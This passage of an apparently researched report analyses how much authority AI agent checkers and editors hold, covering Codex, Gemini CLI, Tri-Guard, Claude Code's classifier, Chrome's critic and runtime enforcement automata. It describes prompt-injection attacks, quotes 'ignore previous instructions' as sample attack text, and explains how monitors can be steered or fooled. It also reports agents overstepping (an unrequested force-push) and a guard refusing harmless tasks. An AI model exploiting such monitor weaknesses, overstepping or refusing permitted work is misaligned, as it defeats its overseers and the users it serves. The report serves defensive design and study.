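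The table gives the number of outcomes by the size of the smallest coalition. "Model Review" is an optional setting in Gemini CLI.

| Configuration | One participant | Two | Three | Not achievable | Average size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
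| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini Default + Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 |
| Gemini Auto-edit + Model Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini Yolo + Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |
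| Gemini Plan + Model Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 |

The settings' names are a poor guide to these results. Switching Codex from Ask mode to Full Access mode adds only two achievable outcomes, but it raises the share that the agent can achieve alone from 53 to 100 per cent. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves it the shell, so every outcome achievable in Build mode is also achievable in Plan mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

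Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They weight all outcomes equally, whether trivial or disastrous. If they missed a route to some outcome, the true System Authority could be higher and the true separation lower. They also count a reviewer as a full participant no matter how careless it is.

### Two reviewers with different powers

When a user turns on Model Review in Gemini CLI, a language model called Conseca examines each call that reaches it. Modes that already require the user's confirmation still do. The same outcomes remain possible, but nearly all of them now also require Conseca's participation. The 11 exceptions finish before the review stage.

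In Yolo mode, which asks the user for very little, Model Review lowers the agent's Principal Authority from 0.916 to 0.468. Conseca's own score is 0.450, but it can't achieve any of the 599 outcomes without the agent.

Codex's Auto mode also has a reviewing model, Guardian, which takes over the user's part in the 279 outcomes that require approval. That part alone would give Guardian the same score as the user in Ask mode, $(279/2)/599 = 0.233$. Guardian can also achieve 134 outcomes on its own, which raises its score to $(134 + 279/2)/599 = 0.457$.

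Guardian gets this additional authority from its own tools, not from rewriting the agent's calls. Codex lets it run commands and send input to running sessions so that it can investigate a request. Guardian's permission profile is read-only, and 104 of the 134 outcomes are reads. Another 27 change something that the profile doesn't protect, such as the settings of an open shell or terminal. In one test, Guardian used an existing database connection to cancel uncommitted changes. The remaining three outcomes are a read of login records and two operations that were possible only because the test gave Guardian administrator rights.

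A checker that only returns yes or no can still gain authority from the tools it uses to investigate, and an editor gains authority from its output even if it has no tools. A company that wants to limit a checker's authority therefore has to consider both its tools and its output. The audit provides direct evidence only about tools, because neither reviewer edits calls and the Gemini configurations excluded custom hooks.

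The definitions still help to answer the objection that an editor adds nothing because the agent could already propose any payment. Editing adds nothing to System Authority, which measures what the whole system can do, but it can change who has to take part. A forbidden payment needed both the agent and the checker before the company allowed edits, whereas afterwards the editor may be able to make that payment alone.

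### Does the agent still take part?

The word "alone" needs a defence, because an editor normally runs only when the agent proposes an action. Strictly speaking, the coalition behind the 9,000-dollar payment to Halden Trading might therefore include both the agent and the editor.

The scores depend on whether the agent counts. If it does, the agent and the editor each score 1/2 for that payment, as the agent and a veto-only checker would. If it doesn't, the editor scores 1 and the agent 0. Chen and colleagues count every participant whose operation or fresh decision the outcome requires, but they treat some earlier steps, such as creating an agent, as preparation. They had no editors to classify, so their rule doesn't clearly settle whether the agent counts here.

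Under a more useful test from Wu and colleagues, an analyst may assume that ordinary services are available, but must not hide a choice that someone else controls. With a veto-only checker, a forbidden payment is possible only if the agent chooses to write it. An unrestricted editor can turn any proposal into that payment. An agent that pays bills all day will certainly propose something, so it contributes only by being switched on, and the editor's authority is unilateral under this test.

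In an intermediate case, the harness calls the editor only when a payment exceeds 500 dollars. The agent then has to propose a payment over that limit before anything can go wrong. It would do so in good faith whenever a large bill arrived, as it did with Northgate's 900 dollars, and an attacker could send such a bill. Requiring the agent's proposal would be a real safeguard only if the trigger were something that a well-behaved agent almost never proposes.

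### Fixed code, and a check on the output

If fixed code replaced the language model as the editor, the editor would disappear from the list of coalitions. Chen and colleagues do not count fixed programs, such as a policy engine or a scheduler, as participants, and treat their behaviour as part of the configuration. The editor would still determine where the money goes, so its absence from the list is easy to misread as a lack of authority.

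The authority has moved partly to whoever wrote the code or can update it, and partly to whoever controls its inputs. Wu and colleagues count the power to update a component when they work out who can cause an action. Hardy's compiler was fixed code too, and a user directed it at the billing file by typing the file's name. If the company's editor is a ten-line program that copies the payee from the scanned bill into the call, anyone who can send a bill can choose the payee.

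Fixed code has the advantage that people can work out what it will do for every input. For example, if an editor replaces any amount above 500 with 500 and changes nothing else, a few minutes' reading is enough to establish that it never raises an amount or changes a payee. The editor is still part of the trusted base, like the trusted transformations in *Agenra*, but it is small enough to meet Anderson's demand for complete analysis, which a language model cannot yet meet.

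The other way to limit the editor is to have a veto-only checker, $G$, examine its output. The harness then runs $G(C(p, x))$, and step 3 of the argument applies again with the editor in the agent's place. A bad call now runs only if the editor makes a bad edit and $G$ wrongly approves it, at least for the property $G$ tests.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a similar arrangement for solvers, programs that answer logical and mathematical questions. Once verified checkers examine the solvers' answers, the trusted base no longer includes those answers, but it does include the specifications, because no tool can establish that they describe the right thing. Language models wrote the checkers, and the models' own tests sometimes passed when the work was wrong. One validator reported complete success even though its rules accepted a false proof. The paper therefore counts a check as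 evidence only if the component being checked cannot influence it.

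## How much authority does a checker have if it can only refuse?

A veto-only checker can't make a forbidden payment by itself, but it can still do damage. If a bug or an attacker made it refuse everything, Northgate and every other supplier would go unpaid.

Refusing selectively is a subtler power, because it lets the checker steer the agent's choices. Suppose the company needs leaflets and lets the agent order them from any printer on its list of payees. The checker refuses the agent's first two choices, Northgate and another printer, then allows the third, Calder Press, whose owner has bribed someone with access to the checker. The checker has in effect picked the printer, but a program that tests payments against the list and the limit would find nothing wrong, because the agent wrote the call and the policy permits it.

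A checker that can only refuse has to wait for the agent to propose Calder Press, which may never happen. One that can also explain its refusals can write that Northgate has been late with recent orders and that Calder is reliable.

### Counting the results a checker can choose

One rough way to compare these powers is to count the different results, $N$, that a checker can choose between in a single decision, and take the logarithm:

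$$D = \log_2 N.$$

This measures the checker's discretion in bits. One bit is a choice between two outcomes, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes. Unlike *AuthorityLens*, which counts who has to take part in an outcome, this measure counts the outcomes one participant can choose between. The table shows the checker's discretion over the company's payments, excluding the memo.

| What the checker can do | Possible results | Discretion in bits |
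| --- | --- | --- |
| Set every payment to 500 dollars by a fixed rule | 1 | 0 |
| Allow or refuse the proposal | 2 | 1 |
| Pick one of four proposals, or none | 5 | 2.3 |
| Set any amount from 1 to 500 dollars, or refuse | 501 | 9.0 |
| Choose any listed payee and any amount up to 500 dollars, or refuse | 100,001 | 16.6 |

A checker that can approve one of four proposals or refuse them all has more than twice the discretion, in bits, of a checker that rules on one, even though it writes nothing. A checker that sees proposals one at a time can make the same kind of choice by refusing them until it approves one. If the agent will make up to $k$ different proposals and the refusals carry no text, the checker can let one of them run or none, which gives it $\log_2(k+1)$ bits. If an agent would try every amount from 1 to 500 dollars until one was approved, a veto-only checker would have about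 nine bits, the same as an editor that sets the amount itself.

A limit on retries therefore limits the checker's authority as well as cost. With at most three proposals, the checker can accept the first, second or third, or refuse them all, so its choice carries at most two bits. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a design for agents with separate verifiers, makes such a limit part of its definition of verification. Each verifier has a fixed budget of rejections, and when the budget runs out, the agent stops and reports which check refused.

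The measure is seriously limited because it counts choices and ignores harm. A single bit might decide whether a 900-dollar bill gets paid or whether a production database survives. The measure also grows when the checker gains options that hardly matter. Letting it write a 20-character memo from the 26 letters and a space would add about 95 bits, far more than the choice of payee and amount together.

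A low score is also not evidence that a checker is safe to run. The fixed rule in the first row has no discretion, but it turns a five-dollar bill into a 500-dollar payment every time.

### Refusals that come with advice

Feedback, the middle case between a veto and an edit, can be described in the same terms. Let $A(p, f)$ be the call that the agent writes after the checker refuses proposal $p$ with feedback $f$. By choosing its words, the checker can bring about any call in the set

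$$\{A(p, f) : f \text{ is feedback that the checker can give}\}.$$

The set contains one call if the agent ignores feedback, and every call the checker can describe if the agent does whatever the feedback suggests. The checker's discretion therefore depends on how closely the agent follows feedback, which nobody can find out by reading the checker's code.

Afoud and Wu distinguish a binding verdict, which the software around the agent enforces, from advice that the agent may ignore. In their account, a model acting as judge gets its authority from that enforcement, regardless of how reliable the model is. When a checker refuses an action and explains why, the refusal binds the agent, but the explanation is advice unless someone tells the agent to obey it.

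The designers of one such checker do tell the agent to obey. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, describe Tri-Guard, a nine-billion-parameter model that reviews each action before it runs. They trained it on examples of agents at work, using analyses written by the larger model GPT-5.4. Tri-Guard reads the user's task, the history so far including the tools' outputs, the agent's stated plan, the proposed call and the list of available tools. It then writes an analysis under five headings and ends with one of three decisions:

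- "Proceed" runs the call as the agent wrote it.
- "Refuse" ends the task without running anything further, and the agent explains why to the user.
- "Update" sends the analysis back to the agent, which writes a new plan and a new call.

Tri-Guard never writes the call that runs, but its instructions ask it to suggest an alternative action when it chooses "update". The message to the agent tells it to treat the feedback as "authoritative", and the agent's own instructions also tell it to follow the guard's guidance after an interruption.

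The revised call goes back to Tri-Guard for another check. The guard allows at most three such rounds per step, and if none ends in "proceed", nothing runs. The same model suggests the revision and checks it, so a mistaken suggestion may well pass.

Sun and colleagues tested this arrangement with four agent models on 51 ordinary tasks, each combined with 40 malicious instructions that appeared either in the user's request or in a tool's output. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded in 74.45 per cent of cases on average, and the agents completed the original task in 28.45 per cent. With Tri-Guard, the attacks succeeded in 10.42 per cent, and the agents completed the original task in 68.60 per cent.

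When the untrained version of Tri-Guard's model was used in its place, it usually refused outright. Attacks succeeded in only about 5.5 per cent of cases, but the agents finished about 26 per cent of the tasks. Training the guard to send plans back for revision more than doubled the share of tasks finished, but it also roughly doubled the share of attacks that succeeded. The training changed the guard's decisions as well as its explanations, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

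Agents usually needed only one revision. Of 1,885 "update" decisions, 93.4 per cent led to "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check, and 2.5 per cent reached the limit. The paper does not separate approvals from refusals in these figures, so we can't tell from them how often the agent took the advice.

Tri-Guard also stopped legitimate work. On harmless tasks from a second benchmark, the four agents refused about 1.6 per cent without a guard and about 15.6 per cent with Tri-Guard.

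### When the reason hardly helps

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) found much less benefit from a similar loop. Its guard receives the user's instruction, the screen state and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the guard blocks the action, it returns a brief reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. The run ends after three blocked proposals.

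They tried this on 45 desktop tasks, each with a trap but no attacker. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history, and the danger is that the agent also deletes entries from other sites.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks safely on its own and the other 37.8 per cent unsafely. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the guard, unsafe completions fell to 33.3 per cent and safe completions stayed at 62.2 per cent. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that would have been safe.

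So feedback rescued one task in 45. The main reason seems to be that the guard seldom detected the danger, and when it detected none, it gave no feedback and the agent carried on. The guard labelled 79.9 per cent of 324 test actions correctly, the best result of any guard in the study, but no guard did well on actions taken from the tasks with traps.

The contrast with Tri-Guard is consistent with the difference in the tasks. The malicious text in Tri-Guard's tests was blatant, with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and the agent could return to the user's request once the guard had flagged the text. Deleting too much history is a less obvious error because it looks like ordinary progress.

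Neither study tested a guard that gives bad advice. Tri-Guard reads the tools' outputs, so the malicious text in its tests reached the guard too, but the attacks were written for the agent. An attacker targeting Tri-Guard could try to plant a suggestion in its feedback, which the agent receives with an instruction to obey it.

### Claude Code's classifier

Two widely used products have checkers that cannot edit an agent's actions, and their designers have taken some care over what the checkers read. One is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released on 24 March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), published the same day, describes it as an alternative to a setting that skips all permission checks.

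Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, so the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs, where prompt injections usually arrive. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict on each call, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged.

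Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's prose and the tool outputs, it did worse on a test set of calls that went beyond what the user had asked for. It missed the fewest dangerous calls when it read only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Anthropic's current documentation adds some sources to this list, including the project's standing instructions in a file called `CLAUDE.md`. According to the documentation, after a refusal the agent in most sessions receives the name of the rule that the call broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of a written explanation.

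This restricts how much the classifier can steer. If it had 20 rule names, it could answer in 21 ways, counting approval, which is about 4.4 bits. Tri-Guard may write up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and with only two plausible choices for each token, a message of that length would carry 512 bits. Few of those messages would lead to different calls, but one could recommend Calder Press, which a rule name can't do.

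After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code brings in the user. According to Anthropic's original post, Claude Code would end an unattended run at that point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. That is more convenient, but the limit no longer ends a long series of selective refusals.

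The user can overrule most refusals. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier should allow an action it would otherwise refuse if the user's message describes that exact action, such as force-pushing a particular branch, which overwrites the branch's history. This exception doesn't apply to a small class of "hard" rules, including the one on data exfiltration.

A wrong approval is the more serious failure here, because the classifier replaces a person who would otherwise have seen the prompt. In Anthropic's first tests, the full classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless calls, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real calls in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the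 classifier treated this as permission to force-push.

People can be much worse than a classifier at refusing dangerous commands. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers and put one clearly dangerous command among each person's approval prompts. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the gap is large enough that replacing the person with the classifier probably improved the check in this setting.

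### Chrome's critic

Google's browser agent in Chrome has a similar checker. A planning model reads web pages and decides what to click or type. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which judges whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. A compromised planner might still influence the critic through the details of the actions it proposes.

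The critic approves or rejects each action the planner proposes. After a rejection, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries again and can return control to the user if it keeps failing. Parker does not describe the form of this feedback or report the critic's error rates.

Parker calls the critic a "high-trust system component" even though it cannot write an action. This makes sense if an attacker may control the planner. A variant of the critic also decides whether the planner may visit a new site. Its approval adds the site to those the agent can use, so a mistaken approval gives a hijacked planner access to another site. Chrome's other protections, including a fixed list of sensitive sites that require the user's confirmation, limit what a mistaken approval can do.

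### A difference of kind, or of degree?

The argument that an editor differs in kind from a veto-only checker depends on who writes the options, not on the number of bits. An editor might have only two possible outputs: return the agent's proposal unchanged, or pay 9,000 dollars to Halden Trading. It would have one bit of discretion, the same as a veto-only checker, but it could make a forbidden payment on its own. A veto-only checker could refuse 500 times in a row, and the agent would still have written every option.

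The argument that refusing and editing differ only in degree starts from what the user wanted. The company wants its bills paid on time and its leaflets from a printer chosen on merit. A checker that can only refuse can defeat both aims by itself, and one that can edit has more ways to defeat them. Between the two, a checker's feedback can range from a bare refusal, to the name of a rule, to a full page of advice that the agent has orders to follow.

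Refusing a call cannot break a rule about what must never run, such as the company's payment policy, so for these rules a checker that can only refuse differs in kind from one that can rewrite actions. Its refusals can still affect whether the agent does what the user intended, so in that respect the two differ only in degree. A designer can reduce this influence with retry limits, short fixed messages and a person who can overrule the checker.

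A checker that refuses actions and gives feedback is safer than one that rewrites them only if the agent would reject a bad suggestion. If the checker writes "pay Halden Trading 9,000 dollars instead", an agent with its own view of the task might object. An agent that treats the checker as authoritative might write the call, and if the same checker is the only check on the revision, the payment goes out. The company should assess such a checker as one that can rewrite actions, because in practice it can.

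## What can enforcement theory guarantee about edits?

Computer scientists studied checkers that rewrite actions long before language models could take actions, in a field called *runtime enforcement*. In this field, a program called a monitor intercepts another program's actions and intervenes before one of them breaks a policy. The field's theorems establish which policies a monitor can enforce, given what it can do to an action. A monitor that edits actions and meets the theorems' conditions is mathematically proven to enforce its policy, but the proof leaves one important choice open.

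### Monitors that can only halt

Enforcement theory treats a run as a sequence of actions, which may be infinite. A monitor can enforce a policy only if whether a run complies depends on that run alone. A monitor can't enforce a rule that encryption keys must be evenly distributed across many runs, because no single run can violate it.

Schneider devised the first formal model of a monitor. His monitors intercept each action and either let it through or halt the program for good. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, modelled such a monitor as a *truncation automaton*. An automaton is an abstract machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them by a fixed rule, its transition function. With $Q$ for the set of states and $A$ for the set of actions, the transition function of a truncation automaton is

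$$\delta : Q \times A \to Q \cup \{\text{halt}\}.$$

The function takes the current state and the program's next action, and returns either a new state, in which case the action goes through, or an order to halt. The state serves as memory. For example, a monitor that caps daily spending could use it to hold the running total.

For a monitor to count as enforcing a policy, Ligatti and colleagues require two things:

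- *Soundness*: whatever the program attempts, the run that comes out of the monitor complies with the policy.
- *Transparency*: if the program's own run already complies, the monitor leaves it unaltered. (A looser version also accepts an equivalent run.)

Truncation automata that leave compliant runs strictly unaltered can enforce only *safety properties*. In this technical sense, a policy is a safety property if no continuation can repair a run that has broken it. The company's payment policy is a safety property because nothing the agent does after paying 900 dollars can make the run compliant again. These automata can enforce nearly all safety properties, provided that doing nothing complies and a computer can decide whether any finite run complies.

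To see why halting can't achieve more, suppose a run breaks the policy now but would comply after one more action. If the monitor halts the program, it cuts off a run that was about to comply, so it isn't transparent. If it lets the program continue but the program stops before taking that action, the output breaks the policy, so the monitor isn't sound.

The veto-only checkers in agent systems are a little more flexible because they can refuse one call and let the agent carry on. But they can't bring back a refused call later, so the same argument applies to them.

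### Monitors that suppress and insert

Suppose the company adds a rule that a ledger entry must immediately follow every payment. This isn't a safety property, because a payment without an entry breaks the rule, but adding the entry repairs the run.

Ligatti and colleagues show that a stronger monitor, the *edit automaton*, can enforce rules like this. Its transition function is

$$\delta : Q \times A \to Q \times (A \cup \{\cdot\}).$$

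The function again takes the current state and the program's next action, but it now returns a new state and either an action or a dot. If it returns an action, the automaton inserts that action into the output and leaves the program's own action waiting. If it returns a dot, the automaton suppresses the waiting action and moves on to the next. To let an action through, the automaton inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To halt the program, it suppresses every action from then on.

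The table traces an edit automaton for the ledger rule. The agent proposes `pay` (a 300-dollar payment to Northgate) and then `record` (the ledger entry).

| Step | State | Waiting action | What the automaton does | Output | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Idle | `pay` | Suppresses it | None | Holding a payment |
| 2 | Holding a payment | `record` | Inserts the held payment | `pay` | Payment sent |
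| 3 | Payment sent | `record` | Inserts the entry | `record` | Entry sent |
| 4 | Entry sent | `record` | Suppresses the original | None | Idle |

The output is `pay` followed by `record`, exactly as the agent proposed, although the payment goes out late. If the agent had stopped after `pay`, the output would have been empty, which complies.

By holding actions back like this, an edit automaton can enforce any *infinite renewal property*, under the same two provisos as before. Such a property places a condition on endless runs. If $P(\sigma)$ means that the run $\sigma$ complies, then for every infinite run

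$$P(\sigma) \iff \{\sigma' : \sigma' \text{ is a finite beginning of } \sigma \text{ and } P(\sigma')\} \text{ is infinite}.$$

An endless run therefore complies exactly when it keeps returning to a compliant point. Under the ledger rule, the run reaches such a point after each entry, and the automaton can then release the actions it is holding. All safety properties meet this condition, so edit automata can enforce everything that halting monitors can. They can also enforce some policies that halting monitors can't, such as a rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything at all.

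The automaton cannot enforce a slightly looser ledger rule, in which every payment needs an entry eventually and payments may overlap. In the endless run "pay 1, pay 2, record 1, pay 3, record 2, pay 4, record 3" and so on, every payment gets its entry, but at least one is always outstanding. The run as a whole complies, but it would break the rule if it stopped at any point after it starts, so the automaton can never release the payments.

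Holding actions back works only if the program can continue as though they had happened. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails in practice. For example, a program that needs a reply to an email can't continue if the monitor holds the email back. The company would have the same problem if its ledger entries had to include the bank's confirmation number, which doesn't exist until the money has moved. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, which presents an enforcer called EnfGuard, calls the ability to hold actions back unrealistic and notes that later research dropped it. An editor for agents will usually have to correct each call immediately.

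### Two editors that satisfy both conditions

Two different editors could enforce the payment policy while leaving compliant payments alone. Editor A lowers any payment above 500 dollars to 500 dollars and blocks payments to firms that aren't on the list. Editor B replaces every forbidden payment with a 500-dollar payment to Calder Press, which is on the list.

| The agent's proposal | Editor A's output | Editor B's output |
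| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 dollars to Northgate (permitted) | 300 dollars to Northgate | 300 dollars to Northgate |
| 900 dollars to Northgate (over the limit) | 500 dollars to Northgate | 500 dollars to Calder Press |
| 9,000 dollars to Halden Trading (not listed) | Nothing | 500 dollars to Calder Press |

Both editors are sound, because they release only payments the policy permits, and transparent, because they leave compliant runs unchanged. Even with a correct proof that Editor B has both properties, Calder Press would still collect 500 dollars whenever another firm sent a large bill.

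The proof still rules out some harmful edits. A sound editor can't turn a harmless proposal into a payment of 9,000 dollars to Halden Trading, as an unrestricted editor could. A transparent editor also can't change Northgate's 300 dollars while the run complies. But once the agent proposes a forbidden payment, the editor may choose any of the 100,000 permitted combinations of payee and amount, or pay nothing. It may also insert several payments, so a sound and transparent editor could respond to a single proposal of 900 dollars by sending 500 dollars to each of the 200 listed payees, 100,000 dollars in all.

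The definition of transparency leaves a further gap, because it protects an action only if the whole run complies with the policy. Once the agent has proposed 900 dollars for Northgate, nothing it does later can make the run compliant. If it next proposes a compliant payment of 300 dollars, the editor may redirect that too and still count as transparent. An attacker who could provoke one forbidden proposal early in a session would therefore remove the transparency requirement's limits on the editor for the rest of the session. The company could close this gap by treating each call as a separate run, but it could then no longer enforce rules that span several calls, such as the ledger rule.

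Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found the problem while checking an example that Ligatti and colleagues had used to illustrate their theory. In the example, anyone who takes apples from a market must pay for them. Ligatti and colleagues had drawn an edit automaton for this rule, and had also proved a theorem that gives a recipe for building such automata. Bielova and Massacci tried to use the theorem to show that the drawn automaton enforced the rule, and failed.

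When a customer took one apple and paid for one, both automata let the sale through, though not always in the same order, which the example treats as equivalent. They behaved differently on runs that broke the rule. In one such run, a customer took an apple, browsed, then paid for two apples and took two. The drawn automaton issued a warning and let the second sale through. The automaton built from the recipe produced nothing, because it outputs only the longest compliant beginning of a run, and this run had none.

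Bielova and Massacci (2012) make the general point in *Iterative enforcement by suppression* that soundness and transparency don't determine what a monitor should do with a bad run. An editor's whole job is to handle bad runs, so the authority it has once both conditions are proven is the freedom to decide what replaces a forbidden action.

### Narrowing the choice

The strictest way to remove this freedom is to require that the output always be an initial part of the run the program proposed. Bielova and Massacci define a form of enforcement with this requirement, and the automaton from the recipe satisfies it. Editor B fails because the agent never proposed to pay Calder Press. But Editor A fails too, and under this requirement one proposal of 900 dollars would block every later payment in the run.

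Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, suggest a milder limit for monitors that can only suppress actions. Such a monitor should remove the actions that break the policy and keep the rest, even in a run that already violates the policy. They show that some limit is necessary, because a monitor allowed to drop any action, even from compliant runs, could let nothing through and so "enforce" every policy that an empty run satisfies.

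Another proposed condition, *predictability*, resembles continuity in mathematics. If a run is almost compliant, the checker's output should be close to that run. If closeness is measured in dollars paid to Northgate, Editor A is predictable because it changes a 501-dollar payment to 500 dollars. Editor B is not, because Northgate receives nothing when the proposed payment is one dollar over the limit. A checker that refuses the 501-dollar payment does as badly as Editor B by this measure, which suggests that predictability can't be the only thing a company cares about.

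A *shield* is an enforcer that an algorithm builds from a formal safety property, typically to protect a hardware design or a trained controller. It changes the system's output only when the property is at risk, and it interferes as little or as briefly as possible.

Someone still has to decide what "little" means. If the company counts the dollars that Northgate loses, the smallest correction to the 900-dollar payment is to pay 500. If it counts the arguments that change, every amount from 1 to 500 dollars is equally close, because each changes only one argument, the amount. An editor that may pick among these 500 results still has about nine bits of discretion.

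Taleb, Hallé and Khoury make that decision explicit in *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces*. They observe that a monitor often has several valid replacements and that the literature gives no guidance on choosing the best. In their model, the monitor compares the alternatives and selects the optimal one. The company might rank payments to the firm that sent the bill above all others, which would rule out Editor B. Whoever writes the ranking then holds the editor's authority, but other people can read the ranking and object to it.

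### Building the editor from the policy

Anyone who writes an edit automaton by hand has to decide what the policy forbids and how to repair each violation. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) wants to spare them the second decision by having an algorithm derive the enforcer from a logical formula. Cassar notes that enforcers are often treated as part of the trusted base, so they have to be correct themselves.

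Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, provide such an algorithm and prove it correct. Their framework can represent monitors that suppress, insert or replace actions, but the algorithm produces only monitors that suppress. It therefore never has to invent a new action, which would be the hardest choice.

Industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, sometimes need a monitor that can insert actions. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) generate edit automata for controllers that malware may have taken over. Their algorithm takes a list of the observable actions and a formal description of correct behaviour over time. The monitor it produces suppresses wrong commands and can issue its own when the controller fails to produce a correct one. They tested the method on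 a simulated water treatment plant with five kinds of malware.

Lanotte and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the problem from securing the controller to securing the monitor, but they argue that this helps because the monitor has a much smaller job. It runs on separate hardware with no internet or USB access, and it enforces a property of the plant itself, so engineers can upgrade the controller's software without changing the monitor. The monitor is still part of the trusted base, but because it is simple and rarely changes, it is much better to rely on than the controller.

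An editor that is correct on its own may fail when it runs alongside another. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) describes two enforcers for Android apps that play media. When the user leaves an app, one makes sure the app releases the media player, and the other makes sure playback has stopped. Each works alone, but when both run, the first may release the player before the second tries to stop it, and the stop command then fails with an error.

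Researchers looked for such conflicts among 25 enforcers and found some. Their method can find conflicts before the app runs because Android apps share a fixed life cycle and the phone's resources have documented rules of use. An agent with a shell has no fixed life cycle, and the resources it uses have no such rules. Claude Code also runs its hooks in parallel.

### Which actions can the monitor create?

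The original theory of edit automata assumes that a monitor can insert or suppress any action. Khoury and Hallé drop this assumption and divide actions into four classes. The examples in the table are theirs, except the last, which was added for this report.

| Class | Can the monitor insert it? | Can the monitor suppress it? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
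| Insertable | Yes | No | A delay before handling a request |
| Suppressible | No | Yes | Sending an email |
| Observable | No | No | A supplier's bill arriving |

Giving a monitor more control over an action provably never reduces the set of policies it can enforce, and often enlarges it. If every action is controllable, the monitor can enforce every policy that edit automata can. If it can only suppress actions, it can enforce only safety properties. If it can only observe them, it can enforce only policies that no run could break.

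The additional control that Khoury and Hallé present as a benefit is also additional authority, and the classes let a designer grant it one action at a time. Ligatti and colleagues mention that a monitor can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. The company could therefore have the agent's harness sign each proposed payment with a key the editor can't access, and have the bank reject any payment whose details don't match the signature. Payments would then be suppressible but not insertable, so the editor could block the 900 dollars but couldn't pay Calder Press. It could still add missing ledger entries.

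The company would lose Editor A's repair too, because lowering the amount also breaks the signature. That loss seems acceptable, since the payment policy is a safety property and a monitor can enforce it by refusal alone.

### When the editor is a language model

A short program like Editor A can satisfy the assumptions behind these theorems, so the company could prove it sound and transparent, but a language model in the same role violates most of those assumptions.

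The theory needs a known set of actions. The set may be infinite, so the unlimited number of possible shell commands isn't a problem in itself, but a command's text may not show what the command does. For example, `./deploy.sh` runs whatever the file contains at that moment, so a monitor that doesn't know the contents can't decide whether the run complies.

Designers also have to choose what happens when an action matches none of the monitor's rules. As drawn, the market automaton halts. In the framework of Aceto and colleagues, the action goes through and the monitor makes no further changes for the rest of the run. A language model will usually produce some answer to an unfamiliar action. That answer may be useful, but nobody specified it in advance.

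The policy must also be formal, so that every run either complies or doesn't, because soundness can't be proved for a vague rule. Bielova and Massacci found this hard to achieve even for the simple market example. They tried to work out the expected output of 15 short runs from the example's English description, but for three of them the description was too vague. A company is most likely to want a language model as its editor where its rules are even vaguer, such as "don't delete anything the user might need".

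The theory also assumes a deterministic monitor, which always gives the same result for the same state and action. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same 900-dollar proposal could become 500 dollars for Northgate on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. An engineer can make the editor nearly deterministic by turning off most of this randomness, but it would still be too complicated for anyone to verify on every input. Testing it on 10,000 proposals would estimate how often it fails on similar ones, but soundness is a claim about all proposals, including those an attacker designs after studying the editor.

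Ligatti and colleagues also assume that the monitored program can't corrupt the monitor. Lanotte and colleagues protect their monitor by isolating the hardware, but isolation can't protect a language model from a prompt injection in the proposal it has to read. If a language model edits proposals, any guarantee about it has to come from outside the model, for instance from a proof of each repair it writes, or from a mechanism that accepts only attenuating edits, which never let a proposal do anything the original couldn't.

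## How can an edited action go wrong?

If a company has no proof about the editor, it has to guard against specific failures. An attacker's text may steer the edit, or the program that receives the edited text may interpret it differently than the editor does. Even a sensible edit can mislead the person who approved the action, the agent that proposed it, or the staff who later read the logs.

### Hostile text reaches the editor

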